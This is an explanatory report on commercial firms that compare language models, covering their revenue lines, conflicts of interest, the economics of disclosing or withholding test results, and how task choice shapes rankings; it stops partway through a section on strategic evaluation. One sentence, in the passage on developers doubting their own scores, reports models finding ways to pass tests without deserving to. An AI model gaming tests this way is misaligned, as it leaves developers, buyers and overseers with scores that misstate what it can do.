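# For-profit firms that compare language models: market incentives, conflicts of interest and credibility

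## What commercial evaluators of language models sell, and who pays

Commercial evaluators of language models are companies that test large language models built by others and sell comparisons between them. A large language model is a computer system that has learned from a very large body of text to reply to whatever a person types. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on models developed by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic respectively. Nonprofits such as METR also test models they did not build, but since 2024 a handful of firms have made a business of it. The developers whose models these firms compare are often their customers.

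One such firm is Arena, which grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Sacra, a research company that profiles private firms, Arena's main business is testing unreleased models for their developers. Visitors use Arena's website for free. They enter a question or task, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer. Arena enters the unreleased model in some of these contests, which it calls battles, and gives the developer the results privately. The developer pays according to the number of battles, votes and prompts its tests use. After the developer releases the model, Arena ranks it publicly alongside rivals' models, using votes from the same body of visitors.

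The public ranking is a leaderboard, a list of models in order of score. Arena computes its scores from votes. Other evaluators compute theirs from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They can sell the same two services, a private run before release (usually called pre-release testing) and a public score afterwards.

### The revenue lines

Arena sells its metered campaigns to model developers and to businesses choosing a model to use. It introduced them under the name AI Evaluations, when the company was called LMArena. Buyers get an analysis of how the public voted, a sample of the underlying feedback so they can check the analysis, and a contractual delivery date. Developers use the campaigns to find out how their own models fare, while businesses can use them to compare several models on the work they have in mind.

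In private benchmarking, the evaluator runs tests for one client and gives the results to that client alone. George Cameron, a founder of the evaluator Artificial Analysis, described the arrangement in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview. His firm sometimes builds a benchmark to an enterprise's specification, and sometimes does the same for a company that wants to understand an AI product it has built. No price list covers this work, and Artificial Analysis asks model developers who want "private benchmarking and launch support" to get in touch.

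Launch support is the service most clearly aimed at the companies whose models are being tested. A brochure from Artificial Analysis (2025) offered to strengthen a client's launch with "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation". Brand assets are presumably logos and charts that a developer can place in its announcement. Design Arena, a younger firm that ranks models by the look of the websites and images they produce, also sells launch-day benchmarking to model developers, according to Sacra.

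Evaluators sell subscriptions to businesses that use models. For a periodic fee, a business gets reports on which models to use and how to run them, access to the evaluator's data, and, at the higher tiers, workshops and advice. Evaluators can also license data to either these businesses or model developers. A company that wants to republish Artificial Analysis's figures must arrange that separately. Design Arena records which answers its users prefer and licenses that record to developers, who can use it to improve their models.

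### Issuer-pays and user-pays

Financial ratings can be issuer-pays or user-pays. Under issuer-pays, the company being rated pays the rater, as when a company that sells bonds pays the agency that grades them. Under user-pays, the people who rely on the rating pay for it, such as the investors who buy the bonds. In *Investing in Vals*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invested in the evaluator Vals AI, and they compare Vals AI to the rating agencies Moody's and S&P and to independent auditors. They do not mention that those agencies and auditors are ordinarily paid by the companies they assess.

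Launch support is entirely issuer-pays. Metered campaigns and private benchmarking are issuer-pays when a developer buys them and user-pays when, for example, a bank buys them to choose a model. Preference data sold to developers is issuer-pays, and performance data sold to businesses choosing among models is user-pays. Subscriptions are mostly user-pays, but the same brochure from Artificial Analysis invited readers to join "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises" as subscribers, so some of the rated companies probably subscribe too.

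The parallel with bonds is inexact because a bond issuer pays for the published rating itself, while a model developer pays for a separate, private service from a firm that also ranks it. Developers cannot buy a place on these leaderboards if the firms follow their own rules. Artificial Analysis states that providers cannot pay for results, changes of method or a listing, and LMArena promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method regardless of commercial interest. Listings are therefore free, and "issuer-pays" describes only where an evaluator gets much of its income.

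The firms have a commercial reason to give the rankings away. *Public Benchmarks Enable Private Evaluations*, Sacra's analysis of Vals AI, argues that a business will pay for a private test only if it already trusts the evaluator's scoring, and that free public benchmarks build this trust. Arena depends on its free website more directly, because the site produces the votes that the company sells.

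### Arena

Arena began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena. Its founders are Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, then postdoctoral researchers, and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who advised the project and had co-founded the data company Databricks. They incorporated it in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Sacra's *Revenue Tied to Lab Testing Cycles* reports that the project had already supported more than 300 pre-release tests by that month. Arena was therefore testing models privately before it had a commercial product. This testing drew an accusation of favouritism towards large developers, which Arena rejected.

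Arena raised $100 million in May 2025 in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, the investment arm of the University of California. The company said at the time that "commercial sustainability should never come at the cost of community trust or great science". Four months later it began selling AI Evaluations. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly three times its May valuation. The venture firm Felicis and UC Investments led that round.

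Arena's revenue grew quickly. LMArena (2026) put its "annualized consumption run rate" above $30 million in December 2025, and Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, announced in June 2026 that the run rate had passed $100 million. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Arena's announcements don't specify the period it scales up, but if it multiplies one month's revenue by twelve, it brought in about $2.5 million in December and about $8.3 million in the month behind the June announcement. Felicis wrote in its case for investing that Arena was on track to exceed $25 million in revenue by the end of 2025. That figure can hardly be booked revenue, because the paid product had been on sale only since September, and four full months at December's pace would have come to about $10 million.

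Arena's customers pay for what they use, Angelopoulos told TechCrunch, as The Next Web reported. Its run rate is therefore not recurring revenue, which a software company earns from subscriptions and can count on next year. A developer that tests many versions of a model in the spring and none in the summer would pay only for the spring's tests. Sacra expects Arena's quarterly income to rise and fall with developers' release schedules.

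Arena's customers are only partly public. The company has named OpenAI, Google and xAI as developers it works with, and The Information, a technology news outlet, listed the same three and Microsoft as customers. Arena's announcements do not break down revenue by customer, or even between developers and enterprises. Sacra infers from the speed of the growth that a few large accounts supplied most of the early revenue, and it also attributes a large share of revenue to pre-release testing. Both are inferences that fit the facts, but Arena has not confirmed them.

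Arena also pays for access to the models that its visitors use for free and for the computing power behind them. Some of the developers that buy from Arena are therefore probably also its suppliers. Part of the January funding was to cover the cost of running models for customers. Arena's costs grow with its audience. Angelopoulos said that by June 2026 Arena had more than 10 million visitors a month and had collected over 82 million votes since the project began. The company had counted about 3 million monthly users when AI Evaluations went on sale.

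With its paid service, LMArena promised to test unreleased models by the same method as all others, keep a sizable part of its traffic for publicly available and open-source models, continue publishing key datasets, and offer flexible prices to nonprofits and to developers that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The announcement named no outside body to check these promises. Arena has since added other products, including a router that picks a model for each request based on past votes.

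### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis tests models on benchmarks and publishes the scores beside each model's price and speed. Micah Hill-Smith had the idea in 2023 while building a research assistant for lawyers. He needed to know which model was good enough for each step, and found that almost nobody was measuring models independently, least of all the trade-off between quality, speed and cost. He and Cameron built a comparison site as a side project and launched it in January 2024. They paid for the tests themselves, which Hill-Smith recalled cost hundreds of dollars. Two years later, he told Latent Space that the firm had just over 20 staff and a business that was "working out pretty sustainably".

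Hill-Smith described two groups of customers. Enterprises subscribe to data and reports, and companies that build AI products commission private benchmarking. The public site is separate, and no one pays to appear on it. This is the founders' own account, given on a podcast hosted by Shawn Wang, known as swyx, whom Artificial Analysis lists as a backer. The same list includes the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, whose start-up programme AI Grant the founders joined, and Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

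Artificial Analysis publishes some of its prices but appears not to publish its revenue. Its 2025 brochure advertised subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter, or $12,000 a year. The firm now lists a Pro plan for small organisations at $417 a month for one seat, about $5,000 a year, which covers the reports, data export and access to the data through software. Organisations with 150 or more employees can negotiate a price for an Enterprise plan, which adds workshops, strategic advice and forecasts of supply and demand for computing power. The entry price has evidently fallen, though a single seat may not be comparable to the company subscription advertised earlier.

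Artificial Analysis aims more of its advertised services at paying users of models than Arena does. Its enterprise offer includes several kinds of report, advisory work and a data service, while its invitation to developers takes up one line at the foot of the page. But a list of services is weak evidence about income, because a few launch contracts with large developers could bring in more than a large number of $5,000 seats. Only the firm knows whether they do.

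### Vals AI

Vals AI builds benchmarks out of professional work. Rayan Krishnan and Langston Nashold, who both studied computer science at Stanford, founded it in 2024, and it raised $5 million that April. Its benchmarks test whether a model can do legal research or analyse a financial filing, whereas an academic benchmark might test whether it can pass the bar examination. The firm works with people in each profession to assemble the tasks, then grades the models' work automatically. It keeps the test sets private and limits how often anyone can run them, because a developer that had seen the questions could train its model on them. It also retires tests that no longer distinguish between models. According to Li and colleagues, this is why Vals replaced its CorpFin benchmark with one on modelling in Excel in May 2026.

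Vals publishes its public scores for free and charges for private evaluations, which it runs on a customer's own data with human review and scoring rules for the customer's field. *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026) introduced Vals Smith, which lets anyone turn a GitHub repository into a custom coding benchmark. New users get 120 free credits, which suggests that Vals charges by use after that.

The users of the evaluations pay for most of this, but software vendors also pay Vals for validation reports on their own finished AI applications, such as a program they want to sell to law firms or hospitals. Sacra's *Application-level AI Validation for Procurement* observes that vendors use these reports as sales material, to get past a buyer's risk committee. This is the same arrangement as a bond issuer paying for its own credit rating.

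Krishnan wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all cited Vals results in their model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its test results. He did not say whether any of them pays Vals. He also announced a $40 million funding round led by Andreessen Horowitz at a $400 million valuation, and revenue eight times that of all of 2025. Without a figure for 2025, it is hard to tell from the multiple how large Vals's revenue is. It is also unclear whether he was comparing a partial year with a full one or a run rate with a total.

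### Design Arena

Design Arena applies the voting method to visual design. A user describes a website, a logo or a game, several models each produce one, and the user ranks the results without knowing which model made which. Grace Li and Kamryn Ohly started it as Harvard students in 2025, after building a game engine with AI models and finding that the games worked but looked wrong. The start-up programme Y Combinator admitted them that summer. Its profile, *Design Arena*, lists their company as Arcada Labs, which is now called Intelligence.

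*Proving AI in the Real World* gives the most detailed account of the firm's growth, but it was published by Index Ventures, which led the firm's $7.9 million seed round in August 2026. It reports that annual recurring revenue rose from $5 million to $60 million in six months, at a profit, with a team of ten. Sacra also estimates $60 million for July 2026, but estimates of this kind often start from what the company has told people, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

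Here consumers pay nothing, and developers pay for private evaluations, preference data, launch-day benchmarking and diagnosis of what went wrong. Sacra believes that a small number of developers supply most of the revenue, and that losing one or two could cut it substantially. Index Ventures wrote that Google used Design Arena to test Gemini 3 before launch and that OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Thinking Machines Lab had used it to evaluate models, but did not say which of these companies paid.

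Accounts differ on how soon Design Arena made its first large sale. In a Russian news item, *Стартап Design Arena привлёк $7,9 млн на платформу* (2026), Li dates the first large contract with a leading developer to a week after launch. According to Sacra, the firm launched in July 2025, first approached enterprises in September and closed its first large deal soon after that. The Russian item says developers are partly buying data on how tastes change from country to country, which the firm can track because users sign in. Developers can train models on this data. Of the four firms, Design Arena comes closest to pure issuer-pays.

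| Firm | Free product | Paid product | Who pays | Latest confirmed figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Anonymous battles between models; public leaderboards | AI Evaluations, metered by battles, votes and prompts | Developers and enterprises, in unknown proportion | Angelopoulos: run rate above $100 million (June 2026). LMArena: valuation of $1.7 billion (January 2026) |
| Artificial Analysis | Public scores, prices and speeds | Subscriptions, advice, data, private benchmarking, launch support | Enterprises for most lines; developers for private benchmarking and launch support | Artificial Analysis: Pro plan at $417 a month per seat. Latent Space: just over 20 staff (January 2026) |
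| Vals AI | Public benchmarks of professional work | Private evaluations, custom coding benchmarks, validation reports | Enterprises; vendors of AI applications | Krishnan: $40 million raised at a $400 million valuation; no revenue in dollars (August 2026) |
| Design Arena | Side-by-side creation tool; public leaderboards | Private evaluations, preference data, launch-day benchmarking | Developers | Index Ventures: $60 million in annual recurring revenue; $7.9 million seed round (August 2026) |

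A fifth firm, Yupp, also tried to build a business on public comparisons of models. It closed in March 2026, after raising $33 million from Chris Dixon of a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz, and attracting more than 1.3 million users. Neither The Next Web nor the Russian item on Design Arena gives a reason. The Next Web concluded that Arena had no direct competitor left, which overlooks Design Arena. The closure suggests that a large free audience is not enough, because a firm must still find developers or enterprises willing to buy the votes its visitors supply.

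Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which hire people to write and grade answers so that developers can refine their models after the main round of training. The evaluators are still small by comparison. Mercor's annualized revenue passed $1 billion in 2026, ten times Arena's.

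## Why rival developers would pay for an outside comparison

Developers buy evaluations for two reasons, and one test can serve both. Marketing demand comes from developers that want a result outsiders will believe, because it helps them sell the model. Diagnostic demand comes from developers that want to know how their model performs, so that they can improve it or choose which version to release. Rules about publication affect the two differently, because a result must be public to work as marketing but is just as useful for diagnosis if it stays private.

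### Why buyers discount a developer's own claims

Customers usually cannot judge a language model before they use it, and sometimes they cannot judge it afterwards. A law firm that asks a model to summarise a contract has to read the contract to check the summary. Customers also cannot try every model on sale. In *LMArena*, a company profile for Contrary Research, Zhang (2025) put the number of public endpoints (addresses to which software can send requests for a language model) at more than 320,000. Many of these presumably lead to the same models, but no buyer could try more than a small fraction of them.

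Developers publish their own test scores when they release a model, and buyers have good reason to discount those scores. The developer chose the tests and settings, and a developer with a mediocre model would also have picked the scores that made it look good. If every developer claims to lead, buyers learn nothing from the claims, even though one may be true. The developer with the best model loses the most, since buyers will pay it no more than they pay its rivals.

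An outside evaluator can solve this problem if buyers believe that it would have published a bad score as readily as a good one. Investors in evaluators naturally think demand for such scores is large. Businesses were buying models from OpenAI and Google before Arena had anything to sell them, so *Investing in LMArena* (Midha, 2025), Andreessen Horowitz's explanation of its investment, goes too far in claiming that "no enterprise will bet their business on systems evaluated by their own creators". TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* more modestly says that Arena's leaderboard influences "funding, launches, and PR cycles". Neither article estimates how much a higher rank adds to sales or investment.

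According to The Next Web, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch a model. They could cite only their own scores, so they evidently think readers give an outside ranking some weight.

Competition makes such a ranking more valuable. If one model were obviously better than the others, customers would not need a leaderboard to find it. When several models are close, a small difference in score may decide which one a customer tries, and each new release can change the order. In announcing its January 2026 funding, LMArena attributed a surge in demand to "intense competition between AI labs". The company was explaining its own success to the press, but the reasoning is sound.

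### Paying for a diagnosis

Arena describes its paid service almost entirely as a way to diagnose and improve models. When LMArena launched AI Evaluations, it said the analytics would help customers understand the "strengths, weaknesses, and tradeoffs" of their models and improve them. Four months later it said OpenAI, Google and xAI were using its evaluations to improve their models. It did not offer developers a better leaderboard position or a certificate to use in advertising in either announcement.

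Pre-release testing also helps developers choose between versions of a model. Arena shows some unreleased models to its visitors under codenames, which LMArena said helps developers "experiment and learn about what to release publicly". For example, a developer can find out whether people prefer a version that writes at length or a terse one before deciding which to release.

Asplund's analysis for Sacra, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, compares Arena to Nielsen, which measures television audiences and sells the figures to broadcasters. Broadcasters use them to decide which programmes to keep and to set advertising prices. Arena's customers may have similarly mixed motives. The same visitors vote in the private tests and in the public ranking, so a private test also gives the developer a forecast of its public score. A developer that picks the version voters like best learns something about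 its model and probably also improves its rank.

A developer may pay for an outside comparison to learn how its model performs or to market the model. The diagnostic value is what it would pay for a result it could never publish, and the marketing value is what it would pay for a published result it already knew. Economists have studied the second case closely.

### Why silence looks like weakness

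*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that when a seller can prove how good its product is but doesn't have to, buyers will expect anything it withholds to be unfavourable. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) reached the same conclusion for sellers that can prove any true claim about what they sell. Sellers therefore disclose voluntarily.

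Suppose the quality of language models is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Each developer knows the quality of its own model and can prove it for free.

If no developer published anything, buyers would pay 0.5, the average, for every model. Every developer above 0.5 could then raise its price by publishing. One whose model has a quality of 0.9, for example, could raise its price from 0.5 to 0.9. Once those developers have published, buyers know that the remaining models are all below 0.5, so they pay only 0.25 for them. Developers between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing, and the price of an untested model falls to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer whose model has a quality of 0 has nothing to gain.

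Unravelling explains why a developer that does not expect to come first might still want a credible score. A developer whose model is worse than 70 percent of its rivals still publishes its score, because buyers would otherwise assume that the model is even worse.

### Adding the cost of a test

Outside tests cost money. Economists added a fixed cost of disclosure to the argument in the early 1980s, and Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a general condition that covers this case. Let c be the cost of a test and P the price that buyers pay for a model whose developer stays silent. A developer with quality x receives x − c if it pays for a test and P if it does not. It therefore pays only if x is at least P + c. Buyers understand this, so P must be the average quality of the models below that threshold:

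P = E(x | x < P + c)

Here E(x | ...) means the average of x among the models that meet the condition after the bar. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average quality below P + c is half of P + c. So P = (P + c)/2, which gives P = c. The threshold P + c is therefore 2c, so developers whose models have quality below 2c stay silent and those above it pay for a test.

If a test costs c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. The fifth of developers below it stay silent, and buyers pay 0.1 for their models, which is that group's true average. A developer at 0.15 would keep only 0.05 after paying for a test, so it does better by staying silent. A developer at 0.5 keeps 0.4 if it tests and gets only 0.1 if it does not. If c rises to 0.5, the threshold reaches 1 and nobody buys a test.

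Most of the developers in this example would be better off if the evaluator did not exist. Buyers would then pay 0.5 for every model, whereas only developers above 0.6 have more than that left after paying for the test. Developers between 0.2 and 0.6 pay the evaluator and still end up with less than 0.5. They buy tests because their stronger rivals have bought them. Buyers still pay 0.5 on average, but 80 percent of developers spend 0.1 each on testing, so developers as a group lose an average of 0.08 per model. The example leaves out a real benefit, since buyers with better information can choose models that suit them better and may spend more as a result.

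The developer in this example already knows how good its model is, so it learns nothing from the test. It pays only to convince others that the model is good, which makes the fee purely a marketing expense.

The cost of disclosure includes more than the evaluator's fee. Bertomeu and colleagues count any harm that follows from publishing, such as a lawsuit or the release of information that competitors can use. They also let the cost vary from firm to firm and assume that outsiders cannot see it. A silent developer might then have a weak model, or a good model and a strong reason for secrecy. When Bertomeu and colleagues applied their theory to managers' earnings forecasts, they found many that were worse than investors had expected. They concluded that costs must vary, because firms with bad news would have kept quiet if every firm faced the same cost.

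Contrary to a common belief, a cost of disclosure does not always lead some sellers to stay silent. If very bad outcomes are frequent enough, buyers may think so poorly of silent sellers that every seller pays to disclose. Some buyers of language models may reason this way. A hospital could assume that an untested model might be dangerous, so even a developer with a mediocre model would need a test to sell to it.

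### When buyers cannot tell who has been tested

The unravelling argument depends on buyers knowing that the developer has a result to show. *Random Disclosure Costs* traces the case in which some sellers have no evidence, and cannot prove that they have none, to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988). A seller with bad evidence can then pretend to have none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this as a common theme of research on why unravelling fails.

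Suppose that half of all developers have no test result, that the other half can publish theirs for free, and that buyers cannot tell which half a silent developer belongs to. Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Developers with results below about 0.41 then stay silent, and buyers pay 0.41 for a silent developer's model. If publishing also costs 0.1, the threshold rises to about 0.52, compared with 0.2 at the same cost when buyers know who has a result.

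Private testing creates this kind of uncertainty. If an evaluator keeps its private tests confidential, buyers do not know which developers are withholding a result, so withholding one harms a developer much less.

### What the right to withhold is worth

An invented example shows how this changes the demand for tests. A test costs $1 million. A published win brings the developer $5 million in extra business, and a published loss costs it $5 million. The developer is equally likely to win or lose, and buyers infer nothing when no result is published.

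A developer with an even chance of gaining or losing $5 million from a $1 million test will not buy it if the evaluator publishes every result, because the expected gain and loss cancel and leave only the fee. If the developer can withhold a loss, the test is worth $1.5 million, which is half of the $5 million gain minus the fee. The right to withhold is therefore worth $2.5 million, the expected loss that the developer avoids.

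The evaluator has a clear interest in letting this developer withhold its results. The developer would pay up to $2.5 million for the test with that right, but nothing if publication were compulsory.

The right to withhold results also attracts developers that expect to lose. With compulsory publication, a developer needs a better than 60 percent chance of winning before the test is worth $1 million. If it can hide a loss, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Suppose half of models are strong and win 75 percent of the time, half are weak and win 25 percent of the time, and developers know from their own tests which kind they have. The table gives the expected results for one strong and one weak developer.

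| Rule | Weak developer's expected gain | Strong developer's expected gain | Evaluator's expected income | Share of published wins that come from strong models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every result published | −$3.5 million, so it does not test | $1.5 million | $1 million | 100% |
| Losses withheld, one test each | $0.25 million | $2.75 million | $2 million | 75% |
| Losses withheld, up to three tests each | $0.58 million | $3.61 million | $3.6 million | 63% |

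In the last row, each developer keeps testing until it wins or has lost three times. A strong model wins at least once in three attempts 98 percent of the time, and a weak model 58 percent. A buyer who sees a published win therefore learns much less than under compulsory publication, where only developers with strong models take the test. Every test in the table is honest, so the published results become less informative only because developers choose which ones to publish. The evaluator, meanwhile, earns more than three times as much.

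Buyers who knew all this would pay less for a published win. If a win were worth less than $4 million, a weak developer would no longer gain from testing, and published wins would become more informative again. Buyers would also grow suspicious of developers that published no result. If they treated such a developer the same as a loser, the developer would lose $5 million by not testing, and even the test with compulsory publication would be worth buying. The right to withhold results is most valuable when buyers do not know how many tests took place.

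### Whether developers need to buy tests at all

Developers can test their own models, and all of the large ones do. They still have reason to pay for an outside comparison to use in marketing, because buyers discount a developer's own results however good they are. They have less reason to pay for one to diagnose problems in their models, since they do not need to convince themselves.

One reply is that developers would find it hard to recreate Arena's pool of visitors, who compare rival models for free, partly because they get access to unreleased ones. Asplund contrasts this with Mercor, which he says charges developers $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs to grade answers. A developer with a popular chatbot can test different versions on its own users, but those users do not normally see a rival's answer to the same question. Arena can therefore measure how people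 choose between different companies' models, which a developer would struggle to do alone.

Developers also have reasons to doubt their own scores. Answers to well-known benchmarks have leaked into models' training text, as Asplund notes, so a model can score well by remembering them. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*, a news report from October 2026, adds that developers had realised their models were finding ways to pass tests without deserving to. Arena's visitors write new prompts all the time, so a model cannot memorise the answers, though it can still learn what kind of answer visitors tend to like.

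### Free leaderboards

A developer can already get an outside ranking for free, because Arena and its competitors rank publicly released models at no charge. In September 2025, the month Arena began charging for evaluations, the data company Scale AI opened a leaderboard called SEAL Showdown. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), the leaderboard used votes from contributors in more than 100 countries. Scale did not pay the contributors but gave them free access to models that normally cost hundreds of dollars a month.

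This objection is strongest against marketing demand. In the calculation with c = 0.1, a developer had to pay the evaluator to get a published result, but these leaderboards publish results for free, and the developer of a popular released model may be unable to avoid being ranked. So the unravelling argument explains why developers care about their rank, but not why they pay an evaluator.

Free leaderboards threaten demand for diagnostic comparisons less than demand for marketing ones, and they may even increase diagnostic demand. A public ranking comes after release, when the developer can no longer change what the public first sees, and it gives little information about why the model lost. A developer that knows its score will be public has a reason to pay to see it early. Some developers also still buy comparisons for marketing, because they may want a result ready on launch day, and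 Arena's contractual delivery dates help with that.

### Buyers' own trials

Businesses can skip the outside comparison and try the models on their own work, and many do. Zhang cites a 2024 report by Scale AI in which 72 percent of enterprises developing AI systems ran their own internal evaluations. Such enterprises are better able to test models than most customers are.

Practitioners treat this testing as part of building software. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes the consultant Hamel Husain, who says that evaluation is "part of the development process rather than a distinct line item". Husain says that 60 to 80 percent of development time on his projects goes to evaluation and studying errors. Goyal (2025), in *Five Hard-Earned Lessons About Evals*, says that a company's tests should let it put a new model into its product within 24 hours, and gives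 the software company Notion as an example. Goyal runs a company that sells testing tools, so he has an interest in raising the standard.

A business that can run its own trial will trust the results over a leaderboard, but it still has to decide which models to try. If it tries three, it may never test a model from a developer ranked tenth, so a good public rank matters even to a developer whose customers test everything they buy. Consumers, journalists and most investors will never run a careful trial. Companies without the staff to run one may pay an evaluator to do it, and Cadena 3 reports that businesses were looking for this kind of help when Arena's paid service appeared. That money comes from the users of models, so it doesn't add to the demand from developers.

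### Are there enough customers?

Thomas Liao, a researcher who had studied the failings of machine-learning benchmarks, made the best-known case against these businesses. In *Why eval startups fail*, Liao (2025) wrote that he had seen people try to sell "evals", or evaluations, in every wave of generative AI but had seen none succeed outside the niche of safety testing, and he offered three explanations. He published the essay in May 2025, the month Arena raised its first $100 million.

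Talented people leave evaluation work because the skills it requires, such as collecting high-quality data, are also needed for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main round of training. Post-training uses far more data than an evaluation does, and improving it can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, while an evaluation can earn no more than someone will pay for the contract. Liao gives the example of three researchers who evaluated agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and left to found a company that builds post-training tools.

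He also thinks that evaluation firms have almost nobody to sell to, because their customers have to be technical enough to build products on someone else's model but not technical enough to test it. He argues that anyone who understands what a ten-point improvement on a mathematics benchmark means could probably run the benchmark, while people who don't understand it want a finished product and have no use for a table of scores. He assumes that companies doing their own post-training already build their own evaluations.

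Liao's last explanation is that large developers will spoil any evaluation that matters. Once a benchmark becomes a target, developers improve their scores on it faster than they improve their models. He writes that large developers have asked employees to vote for their own models on public leaderboards, hired evaluators' staff, offered free computing power in return for better results and asked for private information about how models perform. He does not give evidence for each of these claims.

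### Which demand Arena's growth shows

Revenue at both Arena and Design Arena has grown quickly since Liao wrote, and Arena raised another $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to Cadena 3. Liao was therefore wrong if he meant that no general evaluation company could find enough money to survive.

Much of the money appears to come from the customers he dismissed, the developers that build the models. They have their own evaluation teams, but they still pay for access to millions of people whom they could not easily assemble. He was thinking mainly of companies that build applications on other people's models, and many of those do seem to prefer their own trials.

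Liao was partly right. The customers may well be few, and Sacra describes Design Arena's revenue as concentrated among a small number of them, but each can spend enough that a company does not need many. Yupp, which closed despite having more than a million users, fits Liao's prediction better than Arena does. Mercor's much larger revenue suggests he was also right that post-training pays better.

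Most of the evidence suggests that Arena's growth comes from developers that want to diagnose problems in their models. Its public ranking is free, and customers pay for private analysis. Its metered pricing suits a developer that tests repeatedly while it improves a model. A developer that only wanted a favourable result to announce would need far fewer tests. The statements about OpenAI, Google and xAI also describe customers that want to improve their models.

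But almost all of this evidence comes from Arena, which has a strong incentive to describe its income this way because few people would trust its leaderboard if it said that developers were paying for a better rank. Even if Arena describes the service accurately, its customers may be buying it for marketing. A developer that tests five finished versions in the week before a launch and releases the one with the highest score has bought a diagnosis mainly to look good in public. Improvement is the more likely motive if developers spend steadily throughout training, and marketing is more likely if they spend mostly just before a launch. Arena has not published the timing of this spending, and the link Sacra reports between Arena's revenue and developers' testing and releases is consistent with both explanations.

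Arena's growth is good evidence that some developers will pay large sums for private results. Arena's paid service does not require them to publish those results, so its growth is poor evidence that developers would pay for a comparison they had to publish whatever the outcome.

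## How a comparison is made, and which choices decide the winner

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis compared GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just begun to release, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both scored 53 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of results on ten benchmarks. To produce these scores, the firm had to get access to the models, choose the tasks, decide how and how often to run them, score the answers, weight the scores and publish the total. An honest evaluator could have chosen differently at any of these steps, and some choices would have put Astra ahead, others Fable.

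### Access to the models

An evaluator usually uses a rival's model as any customer would, through the developer's API, a paid connection that lets software send requests to the model. The developer runs the model on its own computers and knows which account sent each request, so it could give the evaluator a better or faster version than other customers get. The evaluator could not detect this from its own account alone.

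Artificial Analysis guards against this with what Cameron calls a "mystery shopper" policy. He told Latent Space that the firm registers accounts "not on our own domain" and runs quality and speed tests through them, so that developers cannot identify the tester. He also said the firm tells the developers it works with about the policy. This warning may matter as much as the tests, since developers who expect disguised accounts have a reason to treat all customers alike.

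Disguised accounts work only for models already on sale. Before release, the evaluator has to test whatever version the developer supplies, and the developer may supply several variants and release only the best.

Evaluators must also decide what to do when a model won't answer. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5 first with a score of 60, and labelled the entry "with Opus 4.8 fallback". The label presumably means that Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, answered requests that Fable 5 declined, so the top score reflected the answers of two models. Fable 5 was also unavailable to customers at the time. If the firm had ranked only available models, Opus 4.8 would have led with 56, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

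### The choice of tasks

Every set of tasks suits some models better than others, so the choice of tasks can decide which model wins. In Artificial Analysis's September comparison, Fable 5.1 did better than Astra on AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Astra did better on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line, and on AutomationBench-AA, which tests routine jobs across several business applications.

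The index also covers mainly English text. Artificial Analysis measures other languages, speech and visual reasoning separately, so a developer that focused on Hindi or Swahili would gain nothing in the headline ranking.

### Public and secret tests

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. This suggests that it had seen the older problems before the test and memorised their solutions.

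Even when a test's questions are secret, a developer that knows which subjects the test covers has a reason to train for those subjects and neglect the rest. Truong, Wang and colleagues consider this case in *Strategic Evaluation*.

Truong and colleagues model evaluation as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer chooses which model to build, and the evaluator then runs the test and publishes the score. The developer wants the highest score, while the evaluator wants the model that does best on everything people use models for, although it does not know all of those tasks. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer builds the best model for that set. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set can guarantee the best model for society, because there may always be important tasks outside it.

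Suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a secret list. The developer does best by maximising its average performance over every task it thinks might be on the list. If there are eight important skills and the evaluator can test only four, a developer that sees the list will train for those four. If the list is secret and the developer thinks all eight are equally likely to appear, it will train for all eight, including the four that the evaluator can't test.

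This result depends on the developer overestimating the evaluator. A developer that correctly guessed the four skills would train only for those, and secrecy would achieve nothing. Truong and colleagues express the dependence as a limit on how far the developer's model can fall short of the best one for society:

shortfall ≤ 4B × TV

B is the largest difference in any task's score between two possible models. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the developer's beliefs about the test differ from the tasks' real importance. It runs from 0, when the two match, to 1, when they give weight to entirely different tasks.

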